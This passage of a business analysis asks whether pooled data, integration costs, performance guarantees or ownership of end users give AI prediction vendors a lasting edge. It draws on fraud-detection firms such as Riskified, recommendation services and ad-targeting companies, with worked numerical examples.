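If pooled data gave Riskified a growing advantage, the company should have had some mix of lower fraud losses, higher margins and more new clients as its network grew. The table shows Riskified's results, with revenue per $1,000 of orders calculated from the totals.

| Period | Orders reviewed | Revenue | Revenue per $1,000 of orders | Gross margin | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
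| 2023 | $123.1 billion | $297.6 million | $2.42 | 51% | $59.0 million |
| 2024 | $141.2 billion | $327.5 million | $2.32 | 52% | $34.9 million |
| 2025 | $155.1 billion | $344.6 million | $2.22 | 52% | $27.6 million |
| First half of 2025 | $70.6 billion | $163.4 million | $2.31 | 49% | $25.5 million |
| First half of 2026 | $78.5 billion | $187.0 million | $2.38 | 49% | $13.5 million |

The value of orders grew 26% from 2023 to 2025, but gross margin barely moved. Much of Riskified's cost of revenue is repayments to merchants for fraud, which stayed at 40% to 42% of the amount it billed them in all three years. Its margin is therefore not directly comparable with that of a company that only sells scores. But if a larger pool of data had made Riskified's decisions much better, and it had kept the benefit, repayments should have fallen as a percentage of billings.

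The benefit may have gone to merchants instead. Riskified's revenue per $1,000 of orders fell 8% in two years, and since reimbursements were a steady share of billings, fraud losses per dollar of orders must have fallen too. Better models could explain this if competition forced Riskified to pass on the gain, but so could a shift toward merchants that sell safer goods. Riskified tells investors that contract terms and "pricing power dynamics" often prevent it from raising prices to cover higher costs, which is more consistent with the first explanation than with a strong moat.

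Retention looks healthier, since existing merchants paid Riskified 5% more in 2025 than the year before, even after subtracting the business of those that left or cut back. Some of this increase would have happened anyway as online shopping grew. But total revenue also rose by only 5%, so new merchants seem to have added little that year. This fits poorly with the view that pooled data protects the vendor, because pooled data should help most in winning new clients.

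The following year, Riskified (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue rose 22% from a year earlier, its fastest growth in over four years, and attributed this to new merchants and additional sales to existing ones. It also said that it won more than 75% of its competitive contests. This is good evidence that merchants like the product, though the win rate leaves out shops that never consider alternatives to the fraud tool their payment company gives them. But gross margin fell from 49% to 46%, and the company lost $9.1 million in the quarter.

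Riskified has never had a profitable year, although it generated $33 million of free cash flow in 2025. It made a profit of $5.8 million in the last quarter of that year, with a gross margin of 57%, but a single quarter is a poor guide to profitability because the mix of orders changes with the season. Its market value passed $1 billion in September 2026 for the first time in a long while, according to Globes' *Riskified hits five-year high* (2026). That is only about two and a half times the revenue it expects for the year, so investors don't seem to consider its position unassailable.

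### Which clients need the pool

More than 90% of Riskified's billings come from merchants with online sales above $75 million a year, and the largest sell tens of billions. At an average order of $200 and a fraud rate of 0.3%, a merchant with $20 billion of sales would see 300,000 frauds a year. It can learn a great deal from its own data and can afford a team to do so. Riskified has already lost business when merchants moved work in-house. The largest contributors to the pool are therefore likely to need it least, although even they can't see how a phone was used at other shops.

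The relevance of pooled data matters as well as its size, because data from one industry does not fully carry over to another. Riskified's margins sometimes fall for several quarters after it takes on large merchants in a new industry or region, until its models adapt to the new patterns of fraud. A startup might therefore be able to compete by specializing in one narrow market. If it handled 30% of orders there, and fraudsters mostly stayed in that market, it would have seen the device from the earlier example 83% of the time. A general vendor with a much larger pool could easily have less data relevant to that market.

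Forter, Signifyd and Sift are Riskified's best-known specialist rivals. All three are private and don't publish comparable figures for retention, margins or dependence on large clients. Forter and Signifyd, like Riskified, sell decisions backed by a guarantee, while Sift mainly sells scores that clients use to make their own decisions. Private investors valued each of the three at more than $1 billion in 2021, but those valuations are too old to be much use. All four companies are over a decade old and still competing, which is more informative. If a larger pool brought an ever-growing advantage, one of them should have taken a clear lead by now. Their coexistence better fits the coverage example, in which several vendors can become large enough to be useful.

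### The pool or the payment relationship

Payment companies can collect pooled data without selling fraud scoring. Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and has offered a fraud tool, Radar, since 2016. It reported $1.4 trillion of payments in 2024, about ten times the value of the orders that Riskified reviewed that year. Some of these payments were for subscriptions and purchases in physical shops, which are less relevant. But even if only half were comparable, Stripe's share would be 12.5%, about five times Riskified's. It would then have seen the fraudster's device 49% of the time, compared with 12% for Riskified. Stripe has advertised that about nine in ten cards that are new to a business have already appeared elsewhere on its network.

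Processing payments gives a company other advantages. Chargebacks pass through the processor, so it gets the label without waiting for the merchant to report it. It can also include basic scoring in its processing fee. For a small shop that already uses Stripe, that scoring costs almost nothing extra and requires no installation, which limits how much a separate vendor can charge. Riskified names payment companies among its competitors for this reason, along with vendors that sell cheaper scores without a guarantee.

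Banks, card networks and wallets can also change how much fraud a merchant has to worry about. Stronger identity checks at checkout can make someone else responsible for fraud losses, and digital wallets such as Apple Pay may have their own fraud controls. Riskified says that such changes have already hurt its revenue. More client data would not help a vendor much if merchants no longer bore the cost of fraud.

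But payment companies don't see everything. Riskified connects to merchants' order, delivery, refund and customer-service systems, and believes this gives it far more data about each order than banks and payment companies have. If a customer claimed that all five coats they bought last year arrived damaged, the payments alone might look normal. A large merchant may also split its payments among several processors, so that each sees only part of its business, while an independent vendor can score all its orders.

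Some card issuers and payment companies evidently want this information. Riskified already shares order data with Capital One, Discover and Bank of America to help them approve legitimate purchases. In August 2026 it announced that it would also supply its risk information to Marqeta, a card-issuing platform (*Riskified und Marqeta gehen eine Partnerschaft ein*, 2026). These deals suggest that merchants' data gives issuers something they lack, but do not show how much anyone pays for it.

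For small shops, the payment relationship is probably the stronger advantage, because it brings a large pool, quick labels and a tool that is already in place. An independent vendor has a better chance with large merchants, which have complicated orders, several payment companies and enough at stake to pay for greater accuracy. To get the same data, a new vendor would have to sign up as many merchants and persuade each one to connect its order, refund and customer-service systems.

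## The view that integration and accountability keep clients

On this view, a merchant that has connected its systems to one fraud vendor stays even when a rival's model is just as good, because switching would mean repeating much of that work. The vendor may also have passed a security review or promised to repay losses, which a rival would have to match. If this is right, a startup that needed a better model to win a client can keep that client after rivals catch up.

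### What replacing a vendor involves

The boot shop's switching cost was $80,000 in the earlier example. The table shows one way to arrive at that figure, with illustrative amounts.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the code that sends orders and acts on scores | $22,000 |
| Finding new thresholds and rules | $10,000 |
| Running both vendors for three months | $12,500 |
| Security and legal review | $12,000 |
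| Procurement and contract negotiation | $8,000 |
| Retraining the staff who review doubtful orders | $5,500 |
| Explaining changed decisions to auditors | $4,000 |
| Mistakes during the changeover | $6,000 |
| Total | $80,000 |

A shop that switches fraud-detection vendors needs a new threshold because a score of 0.3 from one vendor may mean the same risk as 0.6 from another. It pays both vendors for three months because chargebacks can take that long to arrive. A client that switches language-model APIs would instead have to revise its prompts, the written instructions it sends with each request.

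Switching vendors can concern auditors because two equally accurate models can make different decisions. Suppose each vendor would decline 400 of the shop's 20,000 yearly orders, but only 250 of those orders are the same. After the switch, the shop would refuse 150 orders it used to accept and accept 150 it used to refuse, even if both vendors catch the same number of frauds. A shoe shop can probably tolerate that, but a bank would have to explain the changed decisions to its auditors.

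Large companies also take a long time to buy. Riskified typically needs 25 to 55 weeks to turn a promising lead into a signed contract with a large enterprise, and many of these merchants want a pilot first. The delay helps existing vendors keep their clients, but a startup has to get through it at its own expense before winning its first ones.

*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 chief information officers for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). A year earlier, most companies had designed their applications to make swapping models easy, but swapping became harder once they built agents, which carry out a task in several steps. One executive said that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI" and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time.

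Small differences in accuracy add up over many steps. If a model completes each of ten steps correctly 99% of the time, it finishes the whole task about 90% of the time. A new model that manages only 97% per step, because nobody has adjusted the prompts for it yet, finishes the task about 74% of the time. But Wang and colleagues also found that companies were doing less fine-tuning, which makes it easier for them to leave a provider, since prompts are easier to move between models than fine-tuned weights.

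The firm's next survey gives some support to the integration view. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report that many of OpenAI's customers still use older models because they "work well enough". When an established supplier offers a suitable product, 65% of the companies prefer it, citing trust, integration and simpler procurement. But the established suppliers are mostly companies like Microsoft, so this preference is more likely to hurt a startup than help it. And 81% of the companies were using or testing at least three model families, so they had already done part of the work of switching. The respondents were also not a random sample, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI.

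### How a recommendation service fits into a shop

Recommendation services are a good test of this view because they depend on a lot of data from the client and directly affect its sales. For example, an online clothing shop with 40,000 products sends the vendor a catalogue feed, with each product's title, description, price, color and available sizes, and a behavior feed, which records each time a visitor views a product, puts it in the basket or buys it. Dynamic Yield, a recommendation vendor, also uses the time of day, how busy a store is and which products are trending, according to Loyalty360's *Mastercard Acquires McDonald’s Personalization Platform*.

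When a visitor opens a page, the service has a fraction of a second to respond, too little to examine 40,000 products carefully. A fast first step, called candidate selection, narrows them down to a few hundred. One common method represents each visitor and each product as a list of numbers and calculates

match = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

where the u's describe the visitor and the v's describe the product. Training adjusts the numbers so that products score highly for visitors whose past behavior resembles that of earlier buyers. A new product has no buyers yet, so the service needs another way to place it. In November 2025, Amazon added a method to its Personalize service that finds similar items from their titles and descriptions (as listed in AWS's *Document history for Amazon Personalize*).

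A slower model then ranks the candidates, for example by expected profit, which is the probability that the visitor will buy the product multiplied by the profit on it. A coat with a 1% chance of selling and a $60 profit has an expected profit of 60 cents, so it ranks above socks with a 5% chance and a $4 profit, whose expected profit is 20 cents. Finally, the shop applies its own rules, which might remove products that are out of stock or move the new collection up the page.

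The service records what it showed, where on the page, and whether the visitor clicked or bought. It has to allow for people clicking more on whatever comes first. It also has to show some products whose appeal is uncertain, because otherwise it would have no data on whether people want them.

Much of what ties the shop to the vendor lies outside the model. The research firm Sacra points out in *Algolia moves into catalog operations* that shoppers get poor results from even a good model if the size or color fields in the catalogue are wrong. Algolia, a search and recommendation vendor with over 18,000 business clients, sells tools that let a shop's staff fix these fields without help from engineers. In April 2026, it added reports on the clicks, conversions and revenue from each recommendation strategy (Algolia, 2026). These tools and reports give merchandisers, who decide what the shop promotes,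 their own reasons to keep the vendor.

Algolia's competitors Bloomreach and Coveo also combine recommendations with search and merchandising tools, which broadens their contracts and brings in budgets from outside the engineering department (Sacra). A shop that wanted a better recommendation model might have to replace software that three departments use every day. This protects the company that sells the whole package and makes it harder for a startup that sells only the model to win its customers.

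### What the changeover costs in sales

The clothing shop would sell $100 million a year without recommendations, spread evenly over the year. The current vendor raises this by 3%. A new vendor raises it by only 2% at first, then improves steadily and reaches 3% after six months. The gap shrinks from one percentage point to zero, so it averages half a point over a period in which the shop would sell $50 million. The shop forgoes $250,000 in sales, or $75,000 in gross profit if its margin is 30%. In general,

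forgone sales = ½ × initial gap × annual sales × years to close the gap

If the shop gives the new vendor its past logs, the model can learn from them before it goes live, which can make the initial gap smaller and quicker to close.

| What the shop hands over | Initial lift | Time to reach 3% | Forgone sales | Forgone gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 6 months | $250,000 | $75,000 |
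| Past orders | 2.5% | 3 months | $62,500 | $18,750 |
| Past orders, clicks and what visitors saw | 2.8% | 1 month | $8,333 | $2,500 |

Halving both the gap and the time cuts the cost by three quarters. The figures in the last two rows are guesses, but they show why a shop should keep its own record of what visitors saw. The shop already has its past orders, but the record of which recommendations visitors ignored may exist only on the vendor's servers. Within-client learning protects the vendor much less if the client can take most of the data when it leaves.

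Even $75,000 is a small obstacle for this shop. Its recommendations bring in $900,000 of gross profit a year, so the slow start costs it one month of that profit. A new vendor that eventually raised sales by 3.2% would earn the shop an extra $60,000 a year and make up the loss about 15 months after catching up with the old vendor. The shop could also try the new vendor on 10% of its visitors first, which would cut the cost to a tenth if the model learned as quickly from fewer visitors.

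Finding out which vendor is better is harder. Suppose the average order is $100, so the shop takes about a million orders a year, and it divides its visitors evenly between the two vendors. With N total orders, the random error in the percentage difference between the two groups is about 2/√N. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, the shop would need about 314,000 orders, which takes nearly four months. For a difference of 0.2 points, it would need 7.8 million orders, or almost eight years. Counting clicks gives a quicker but less useful answer, because some people who click on a recommended coat would have bought it anyway.

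A cautious manager may decide that a gain nobody can measure isn't worth the trouble of switching vendors. But the current vendor can't prove that it is slightly better either, so a manager who sees no difference may take the cheaper offer.

### What became of the recommendation vendors

McDonald's bought Dynamic Yield in March 2019 and built its technology into drive-thrus and ordering kiosks in several countries, according to Restaurant & Café's *Mastercard Completes Purchase of McDonald's Personalisation Platform*. Mastercard agreed to buy the company in December 2021 (Mastercard, 2021), and McDonald's said it would keep using and extending the technology. So McDonald's planned to keep a vendor built into its ordering system even though it no longer wanted to own the company.

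The price is less encouraging, since Mastercard paid about $320 million for Dynamic Yield, $7 million less than McDonald's had paid three years earlier (Harvard D3's *Dynamic Yield*). If deep integration with one of the world's largest restaurant chains had created a strong moat, Dynamic Yield should have become more valuable. Perhaps other restaurants were reluctant to share data with a vendor that McDonald's owned, in which case the price is weak evidence about recommendation vendors in general. Mastercard already sold loyalty and marketing services, so it had an obvious way to bring in new clients.

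Other vendors have been buying each other. Algolia bought Search.io, partly to improve its recommendations (KMWorld). In May 2026 Zoovu, which helps shoppers find products on the sites of companies like Bosch and Canon, bought XGEN AI, a search and recommendation vendor. Zoovu wants a single product to replace the five to seven vendors that a shop typically uses for this work, according to Shopifreaks' *Zoovu acquires XGEN AI to unify search, recommendations, and conversational AI* (2026). The plan can work only if shops are willing to drop several vendors they have already integrated.

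Constructor, which also sells search and recommendations together, reported 82% growth in customers in its 2026 financial year (Agile Brand Guide). Some of the new customers may have had no vendor before, but large retailers usually have something in place already. Integration evidently doesn't stop a good competitor from growing quickly.

### Selling responsibility for the result

A vendor can also make itself harder to replace by accepting the consequences of a wrong prediction. Riskified charges a percentage of each order it approves, and its fraud guarantee generally covers the full amount. Signifyd also charges a percentage of approved orders and nothing for those it declines as fraud (Redo's *Signifyd pricing and what the other fraud guarantee platforms charge* (2026)).

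Suppose the fee is 0.25% and one approved order in a thousand is fraudulent. On a $200 order, the vendor earns 50 cents and expects to repay 20 cents, which leaves 30 cents for all its other costs. A single fraud uses up the fees from 400 orders. If the fraud rate doubles, only 10 cents per order is left.

These terms also give the vendor a reason to be too cautious. The vendor earns so little on a legitimate order that, considered individually, an order is worth approving only if the risk of fraud is below 0.25%. The boot shop, which makes $80 on a legitimate order, would accept a risk of up to 36% if it bore the loss itself. The contract therefore also has to discourage the vendor from rejecting legitimate orders. According to Bain, vendors such as Signifyd and Riskified promise to approve a higher share of orders than the retailer could in-house.

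At the end of 2025, Riskified had $60.8 billion of guarantees outstanding, most of which expire six months after the purchase. It would owe that much only if every order were fraudulent, and it has historically paid out on about 0.1%. Payouts came to $143.2 million in 2025. If they had been 50% higher, the extra $72 million would have been more than twice the company's free cash flow, though it had $297.6 million in cash, deposits and short-term investments. Riskified also warns that it developed its models mostly during years of economic growth and has not tested them much in a recession.

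A startup would find this harder. If it guaranteed a million $200 orders a year on the terms above, it would collect $500,000 in fees and expect to repay $200,000. If frauds were independent, repayments would rarely exceed $220,000. But fraudsters copy each other. If they found a type of fraudulent order that the model approved and placed 3,000 of them before the first chargebacks arrived, the startup would owe another $600,000, more than the year's fees. It needs capital or insurance to cover such a loss, and it can learn little from its own records about how likely one is.

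Riskified also says that if any jurisdiction classified it as an insurance company because of its guarantee, it could face higher compliance costs or limits on what it sells. Such guarantees typically don't protect clients from "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they really made, according to Stripe's *Chargeback prevention tools*. But friendly fraud is hard to distinguish from other fraud in practice, and Riskified says it may have to pay for some of these disputes anyway.

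A guarantee protects a vendor only against rivals that can't afford to offer one. A well-funded newcomer can make switching safer by offering its own guarantee, which would cover the merchant's losses if the unfamiliar model let fraud through. A merchant large enough to absorb its own losses may well prefer cheaper fraud scores with no guarantee.

An uptime commitment is a smaller obligation for the vendor. A promise of 99.9% availability allows almost nine hours of failure a year, and 99.99% allows 53 minutes. The clothing shop sells about $11,000 of goods an hour, so an outage that stopped its checkout would soon cost it more than the partial refund of fees that vendors usually offer. The client is paying mainly for spare servers, often in several regions, that make a failure less likely. Algolia uses uptime agreements and its reputation with large companies to compete against cheaper open-source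 products (Sacra).

To get a security certificate, a vendor must have an outside auditor check how it protects data. a16z advises startups that buyers now also want continuous assurance and ask whether the vendor trains on their data and how it logs prompts. A vendor without good answers may never get a trial. But its competitors can get the same certificates, so certificates do more to keep out very new companies than to distinguish established ones.

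Vendors may also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a client's losses from legal claims. Riskified indemnifies merchants against claims that its product infringes someone's intellectual property, and says it can't reasonably estimate the most it might have to pay. A language-model vendor could make a similar promise about copyright in the text its model produces. A careful client will value the same indemnity less from a startup with $3 million in the bank than from Microsoft.

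### What coding agents change

The main objection to the integration view is that moving software to another vendor has become much easier. Many companies that host language models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a client may need to change little more than an address and a model name to switch between them. Typesense, an open-source search engine, publishes guides for switching from Algolia, a competitor. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, can do much of the remaining work, such as matching one vendor's data fields to another's. In 2025, a chief technology officer told Wang and colleagues that AI generated nearly 90% of the company's code.

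Suppose agents cut the boot shop's coding cost from $22,000 to $4,000 and halve the cost of finding new thresholds. The total switching cost falls from $80,000 to $57,000. If a rival matches the vendor's quality and charges $10,000, the most the vendor can charge for the year falls from $90,000 to $67,000. The vendor loses serious pricing power, but more than two thirds of the switching cost remains.

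The remaining work is mostly testing and approval. Agents can test the new model by running thousands of old orders through it overnight, but the shop still has to wait for chargebacks to see how it performs on new ones. Someone at the shop also has to approve the contract and take the blame if the new vendor turns away good customers. a16z argues that agents may remove the advantage of a product the staff already know, but not the advantage of the operational logic and context built into it.

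This reply is much more convincing for a bank than for a five-person shop, which may have no auditor or formal security review. If coding makes up $6,000 of the shop's $7,000 switching cost, agents could remove most of the vendor's protection. SignalFire's *Moats are for castles* (2026) also argues that being part of a client's workflow is a weak defense if a general-purpose agent can do the whole task. The client might then need neither the old vendor nor a direct replacement.

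Vendors can try to make leaving harder by offering features that work only on their own systems. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) compares this with Oracle's PL/SQL, a programming language that runs only in Oracle's databases. Companies wrote decades of business logic in PL/SQL and had to rewrite all of it to leave Oracle. Coding agents are well suited to translating old code, so this strategy may work less well than it did for Oracle. Clients are also warier of lock-in now. IBM (2026) urges technology chiefs to build systems that let them change models without major re-engineering.

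Clients sometimes have to migrate even if they want to stay, and a client that has to redo its integration anyway might as well ask other vendors for a quote. In October 2025, Amazon announced that it would end support for its Fraud Detector service a year later (Classmethod, *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions*, 2026). In June 2026 it stopped developing Kendra, a search service for company documents. As of July, the recommended replacement connected to 7 types of data source, compared with Kendra's 32. Amazon will also add no new models to an older version of its agent service, so clients that want them will have to move. Personalize was not on Amazon's list of affected services in July.

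## The view that whoever owns the end user keeps the profit

On this view, the company that holds people's attention will keep most of the profit, however good its suppliers' models are. A boot shop that replaces its fraud-detection vendor keeps its shoppers, and the vendor can't take them to a different shop.

In the earlier example, the shop would pay its current vendor up to $180,000 a year. If serving the shop costs the vendor $20,000, any fee between those amounts leaves both companies better off than parting, and where it settles depends on how well each would do without the other. A vendor with no other use for these shoppers should accept anything above $20,000. If it could instead send them to another shop and earn $60,000 in commission, it would refuse any offer below $80,000. Having its own users would therefore raise the vendor's minimum fee without changing the most the shop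 would pay.

### From aggregation theory to AI labs

The best-known version of this argument is aggregation theory, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson set out in 2015 in Stratechery's *Aggregation Theory*. Thompson divides a consumer market into suppliers, distributors and consumers. In extracts quoted by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, he argues that the best way to make outsize profits is to monopolize one of these parts or combine two of them. Before the internet, combining two parts depended on controlling distribution. A newspaper, for example, owned the delivery trucks and employed the writers.

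Online distribution costs almost nothing, so the company that attracts the most users has the advantage. Suppliers follow the users, which improves the service and attracts more users. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, an extract from a later essay by Thompson, gives the examples of Google with web pages and Airbnb with rooms. The suppliers become easy to replace, and the company with the users can set the terms.

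This theory fits the boot shop less well than it fits Google. Google has power over websites because a site that leaves its search results loses a large part of its audience. A fraud vendor with 1,000 clients loses little business if the boot shop leaves, so the shop has little power over the vendor even though it owns its customers. Only the largest clients, such as the three merchants that bring in a quarter of Riskified's revenue, resemble Thompson's aggregators.

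The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI labs in *A Change in AI Strategy*. He argues that models have become commodities and that "distribution has become the moat". He reports that token usage has risen 50% since July while prices have fallen 41%, which would mean total spending fell by a little over a tenth. He advises labs to resell other companies' models, to control the interface people use, and to collect data on which model handles each task best.

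Most of Tunguz's evidence concerns falling prices, which supports the first half of the argument better than the second. He attributes the rise in OpenAI's annualized revenue, now about $70 billion, to price cuts and reselling, so that growth is weak evidence about the interface. One of his examples even favors a hidden supplier. TypeSafe, which has no consumer product, sells Jev, a model for simple decisions such as classification that is replacing general language models for some work. But TypeSafe charges roughly one seventy-fifth of their price and may not be making much money.

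### What a prediction about an ad is worth

Ad targeting is a better test of this view because the companies that make the predictions often own neither the page where an ad appears nor the shop that pays for it. They have also been in business long enough to have lost access to other companies' users, so there is a record of how that loss affected them.

Suppose someone opens a news site. While the page loads, the site's software sends a request to an exchange, which auctions the space. The request describes the page, the size of the ad and the type of device. It may also include an identifier, a code that lets an ad company recognize the same browser or phone elsewhere. The exchange passes the request to several buyers. A buyer working for the boot shop looks up the identifier and finds that this person was comparing hiking boots yesterday. Its model estimates a 1% chance of a click and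 a 5% chance of a purchase after the click. If a purchase is worth $40 to the shop, showing the ad is worth

0.01 × 0.05 × $40 = $0.02

or $20 per thousand ads. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, the buyer bids less than this, because at $20 the shop would gain nothing. It therefore has to predict what its competitors will bid as well as what the person will do. All this takes a fraction of a second. If the person later buys the boots, the identifier connects the purchase to the ad, and the model gets another example to learn from.

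Without the identifier, the buyer might know only that 0.2% of the site's readers click on such ads, and the same calculation gives $4 per thousand. The usual loss is smaller, because the buyer can infer something about the reader from the page, but the example shows how much of the value can come from knowing who the person is.

The vendor's income depends on that difference. Suppose the site has a million ads to sell at $8 per thousand, and a tenth of them would go to people with a 1% chance of clicking. With identifiers, the shop buys those 100,000 ads for $800 and gets $2,000 of value. The prediction is worth $1,200 to the shop, and the vendor's fee has to come out of that. If another company takes the identifiers away, the shop can expect only $4 of value from each thousand ads, so it buys none. The prediction is then worth nothing to the shop, even though the vendor's model is as good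 as before.

### What Apple's restrictions did

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could read a phone's advertising identifier by default. If someone tapped an ad for running shoes on Instagram, which Meta owns, and then bought a pair in the Nike app, Nike could send Meta the purchase and the identifier, so Meta could tell that the ad had worked. Under the new rule, called App Tracking Transparency, roughly 80–85% of those who saw the prompt refused, according to press and analytics reports cited in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024).

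Aridor and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing two types of Meta campaign run by the same advertisers. One type aimed for purchases on the advertiser's own site, which Meta could no longer observe for people who refused, and the other aimed for clicks, which happened on Meta's own apps. The two had followed similar trends before the rule. Afterward, the share of people who clicked fell by 0.52 percentage points in the purchase campaigns relative to the click campaigns, a 37% drop from the starting level of 1.4%.

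They also looked at 1,801 online retailers, comparing those that got an above-median share of revenue from Facebook and Instagram visitors with the rest. Over the 18 months after the rule, the more dependent group had 22% fewer orders and 39% less revenue than if it had followed the other group's trend. Smaller firms suffered most, mainly because they won fewer new customers. The published version, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2025), estimates a loss of 8% to 40%, depending on the method.

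The lower end of that range seems more believable. In the year before the rule, visits from Meta accounted for about 1% of revenue at the typical retailer and 18% at the 95th percentile. These figures understate Meta's role because they credit each sale to the last place the buyer came from. Even so, worse ads on Meta seem unlikely to have removed two fifths of a typical retailer's sales.

Meta's losses complicate the view that owning the end user is enough. Its billions of users kept using its apps, but its ads depended on data about what people did in other companies' apps, which Apple could restrict because it controlled the phone. Google gained about 5 to 7 percentage points of market share among the advertisers most dependent on Meta, perhaps because it can infer what someone wants from a search for hiking boots without data from another app. Meta has since recovered, with revenue up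 26% in the third quarter of 2026 (何, 2026, *AppLovin 新廣告模型助攻遊戲業務 營收季增 55% 至 21.8 億美元*). A company with its own users could rebuild its targeting from what they did in its own apps, an option that a supplier without users would not have.

Websites also got through an earlier restriction fairly well. In September 2020, Apple blocked third-party cookies, small files that let ad companies recognize a browser on different sites, in every iPhone browser, including Google's Chrome, because they all ran on Apple's engine. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared what the same websites earned from iPhone and Android users, using 100,000 ads a month from January 2020 to September 2021. Pay per iPhone ad fell 1.2% at the average website and more at large ones, but by about June 2021 it had returned to the Android level. Pay for ads on desktop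 computers, where advertisers could still recognize many of the same people, temporarily rose 3.7%.

Older estimates of an identifier's value are much higher. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) summarizes research in which people who opted out of behavioral ads brought in 52% less revenue per ad. Both findings could be right, because an advertiser that can choose between readers will pay more for one it recognizes, but may still buy ads when it recognizes nobody. Kircher and colleagues also suspect that the industry found other ways to track people. Their study measures revenue per ad rather than total revenue, and its last months overlap with Apple's rule for apps, which may have pushed some money back to websites. Still, the study suggests that the owners of an audience can recover from losing tracking once their suppliers have replaced it.

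### Three ad companies in 2026

Criteo, The Trade Desk and AppLovin all predict how people will respond to ads. The table shows their results for the third quarter of 2026. The figures come from *Criteo net income drops 85% as third-quarter revenue falls 11%* (Rijo, 2026), *Trade Desk revenue drops 0.5%, its first decline since its 2016 IPO* (Rijo, 2026) and *AppLovin revenue gains 55% to $2.18bn as new ad models lift gaming* (Rijo, 2026).

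| Company | Revenue | Change in a year | Net income | Change in a year | Profit per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | $416 million | −11% | $6 million | −85% | $1 |
| The Trade Desk | $736 million | −0.5% | $38 million | −67% | $5 |
| AppLovin | $2,185 million | +55% | $1,440 million | +72% | $66 |

Criteo became known for showing people ads for products they had recently looked at, which depends on recognizing them on other companies' sites. Its clients spent 9% more through its systems than a year earlier, at constant exchange rates, but it kept 17% less after paying for ad space. That is about 20 cents of each dollar spent, down from roughly 26. Payments to media owners rose from 38.7% to 42.3% of revenue. Criteo has also been hurt by client budget cuts and lost contracts, according to Boursorama's *Criteo pâtit toujours d'une baisse des budgets de ses clients* (2026).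 Cutbacks by two clients reduced its 2026 business in retail media, the ads that shops sell on their own sites, by $75 million, Rijo reports in *Criteo cuts 2026 outlook* (2026).

This is close to what the view predicts for a company that operates between clients that own the customers and media companies that own the audience. But it comes five years after Apple's rule and doesn't show how much of Criteo's trouble Apple caused. Fashion brands and large advertisers were cutting their budgets anyway, and a one-time $6 million tax charge makes the fall in profit look worse than it was.

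The Trade Desk sells software that advertisers and their agencies use to buy ads on websites, apps and streaming television, and charges a percentage of what they spend (Morningstar's *The Trade Desk Inc*). Its revenue was flat in the third quarter of 2026, even with money coming in from the US midterm elections. A partner deal that won't recur added three percentage points to growth, and without it revenue would have fallen about 3.5% (Rijo, 2026, *Trade Desk's flat Q3 included 3 points from a partner deal*). A year earlier revenue had grown 18%, and the chief executive, Jeff Green, had dismissed Amazon as a direct competitor, according to PPC Land. The company expects revenue in the last quarter of 2026 to be about 11% lower than a year before. Profit has also fallen, much of it because of restructuring costs and a high tax bill. The revenue figures alone don't show whether Amazon and other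 companies with their own audiences took the business.

AppLovin is the strongest evidence against the view. It places ads inside mobile games and apps, and most people who see them have probably never heard of the company. Its games business grew nearly 50% in a year (Mobilegamer.biz, *AppLovin posts record revenue of $2.2bn in Q3*, 2026). During the quarter, it began using new models to predict which ad to show and how much to bid. Installs rose only 2%, so nearly all of the growth came from earning more per install.

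### What AppLovin controlled

Better models can't be the whole explanation, because Criteo and The Trade Desk also employ capable engineers and can read the same research. AppLovin also has MAX, software that game developers use to auction their ad space. AppLovin runs the auction and bids in it for its advertisers, so it sees a large supply of ad space and what happens after it wins a bid. In 2021 it bought Adjust, a company that measures which ads lead to installs, and for several years it owned game studios that supplied data on players. Zacks' *AppLovin's High Revenue-to-Profit Conversion is the Story* (2026) describes MAX and AppLovin's AXON models as reinforcing a "data flywheel".

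Games suit this arrangement. Someone who sees an ad for a puzzle game can install it within a minute and start spending money the same day. The game's developer has good reason to report that spending to AppLovin, because the data helps AppLovin find similar players. Even without an identifier, AppLovin can learn which ads work in which games. Criteo mostly has to buy ad space through other companies' systems and may never learn why it lost an auction.

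AppLovin evidently considers this data worth defending. In September 2026 it asked a court to stop Unity, a competitor, from collecting data through software that checks the quality of ads, 何 reports. AppLovin also faces lawsuits. A shareholder says it misled investors about how fast its models were improving, and San Diego County is suing it over adult ads in children's games. AppLovin says the allegations lack merit. A bigger long-term risk may be that it still depends on Apple's and Google's phones, and either company could further limit what apps can share.

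AppLovin's results contradict the simple claim that profit goes to whoever owns the end user, because game developers own the players, yet AppLovin keeps 66% of its revenue as profit. The results fit Thompson's original theory better, because AppLovin combined access to ad space with the predictions that decide how to use it, and many of the developers it deals with are too small to bargain hard. A startup that sells only predictions has no equivalent of that access, which is probably better protected than the predictions.

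Magnite, another intermediary, runs ad auctions for publishers and television companies. Its net income rose 70% to $34 million in the same quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Magnite net income gains 70% to $34m*). Streaming television brought in just over half of what it kept after paying for ad space. But political ads brought in nearly three times what it had forecast, and it expects growth to slow to 10% in 2027 once that money is gone. Its profit is good evidence that a company can make money without consumers of its own, but weaker evidence that it has a lasting advantage.

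### The case for staying neutral

A supplier with no consumer product can serve competitors that would never use the same consumer platform. Two boot shops may both send their orders to an independent fraud vendor, but neither would send them to a vendor the other owned. The vendor can recognize a phone across four shops only because all four trust it with their orders. The Trade Desk makes a similar pitch to advertisers, promising "objective, data-rich buying across channels and partners" (AdNews' *The Trade Desk better than expected revenue* (2025)). A shoe brand might reasonably wonder whether Amazon, which sells both ad space and shoes, would be as objective.

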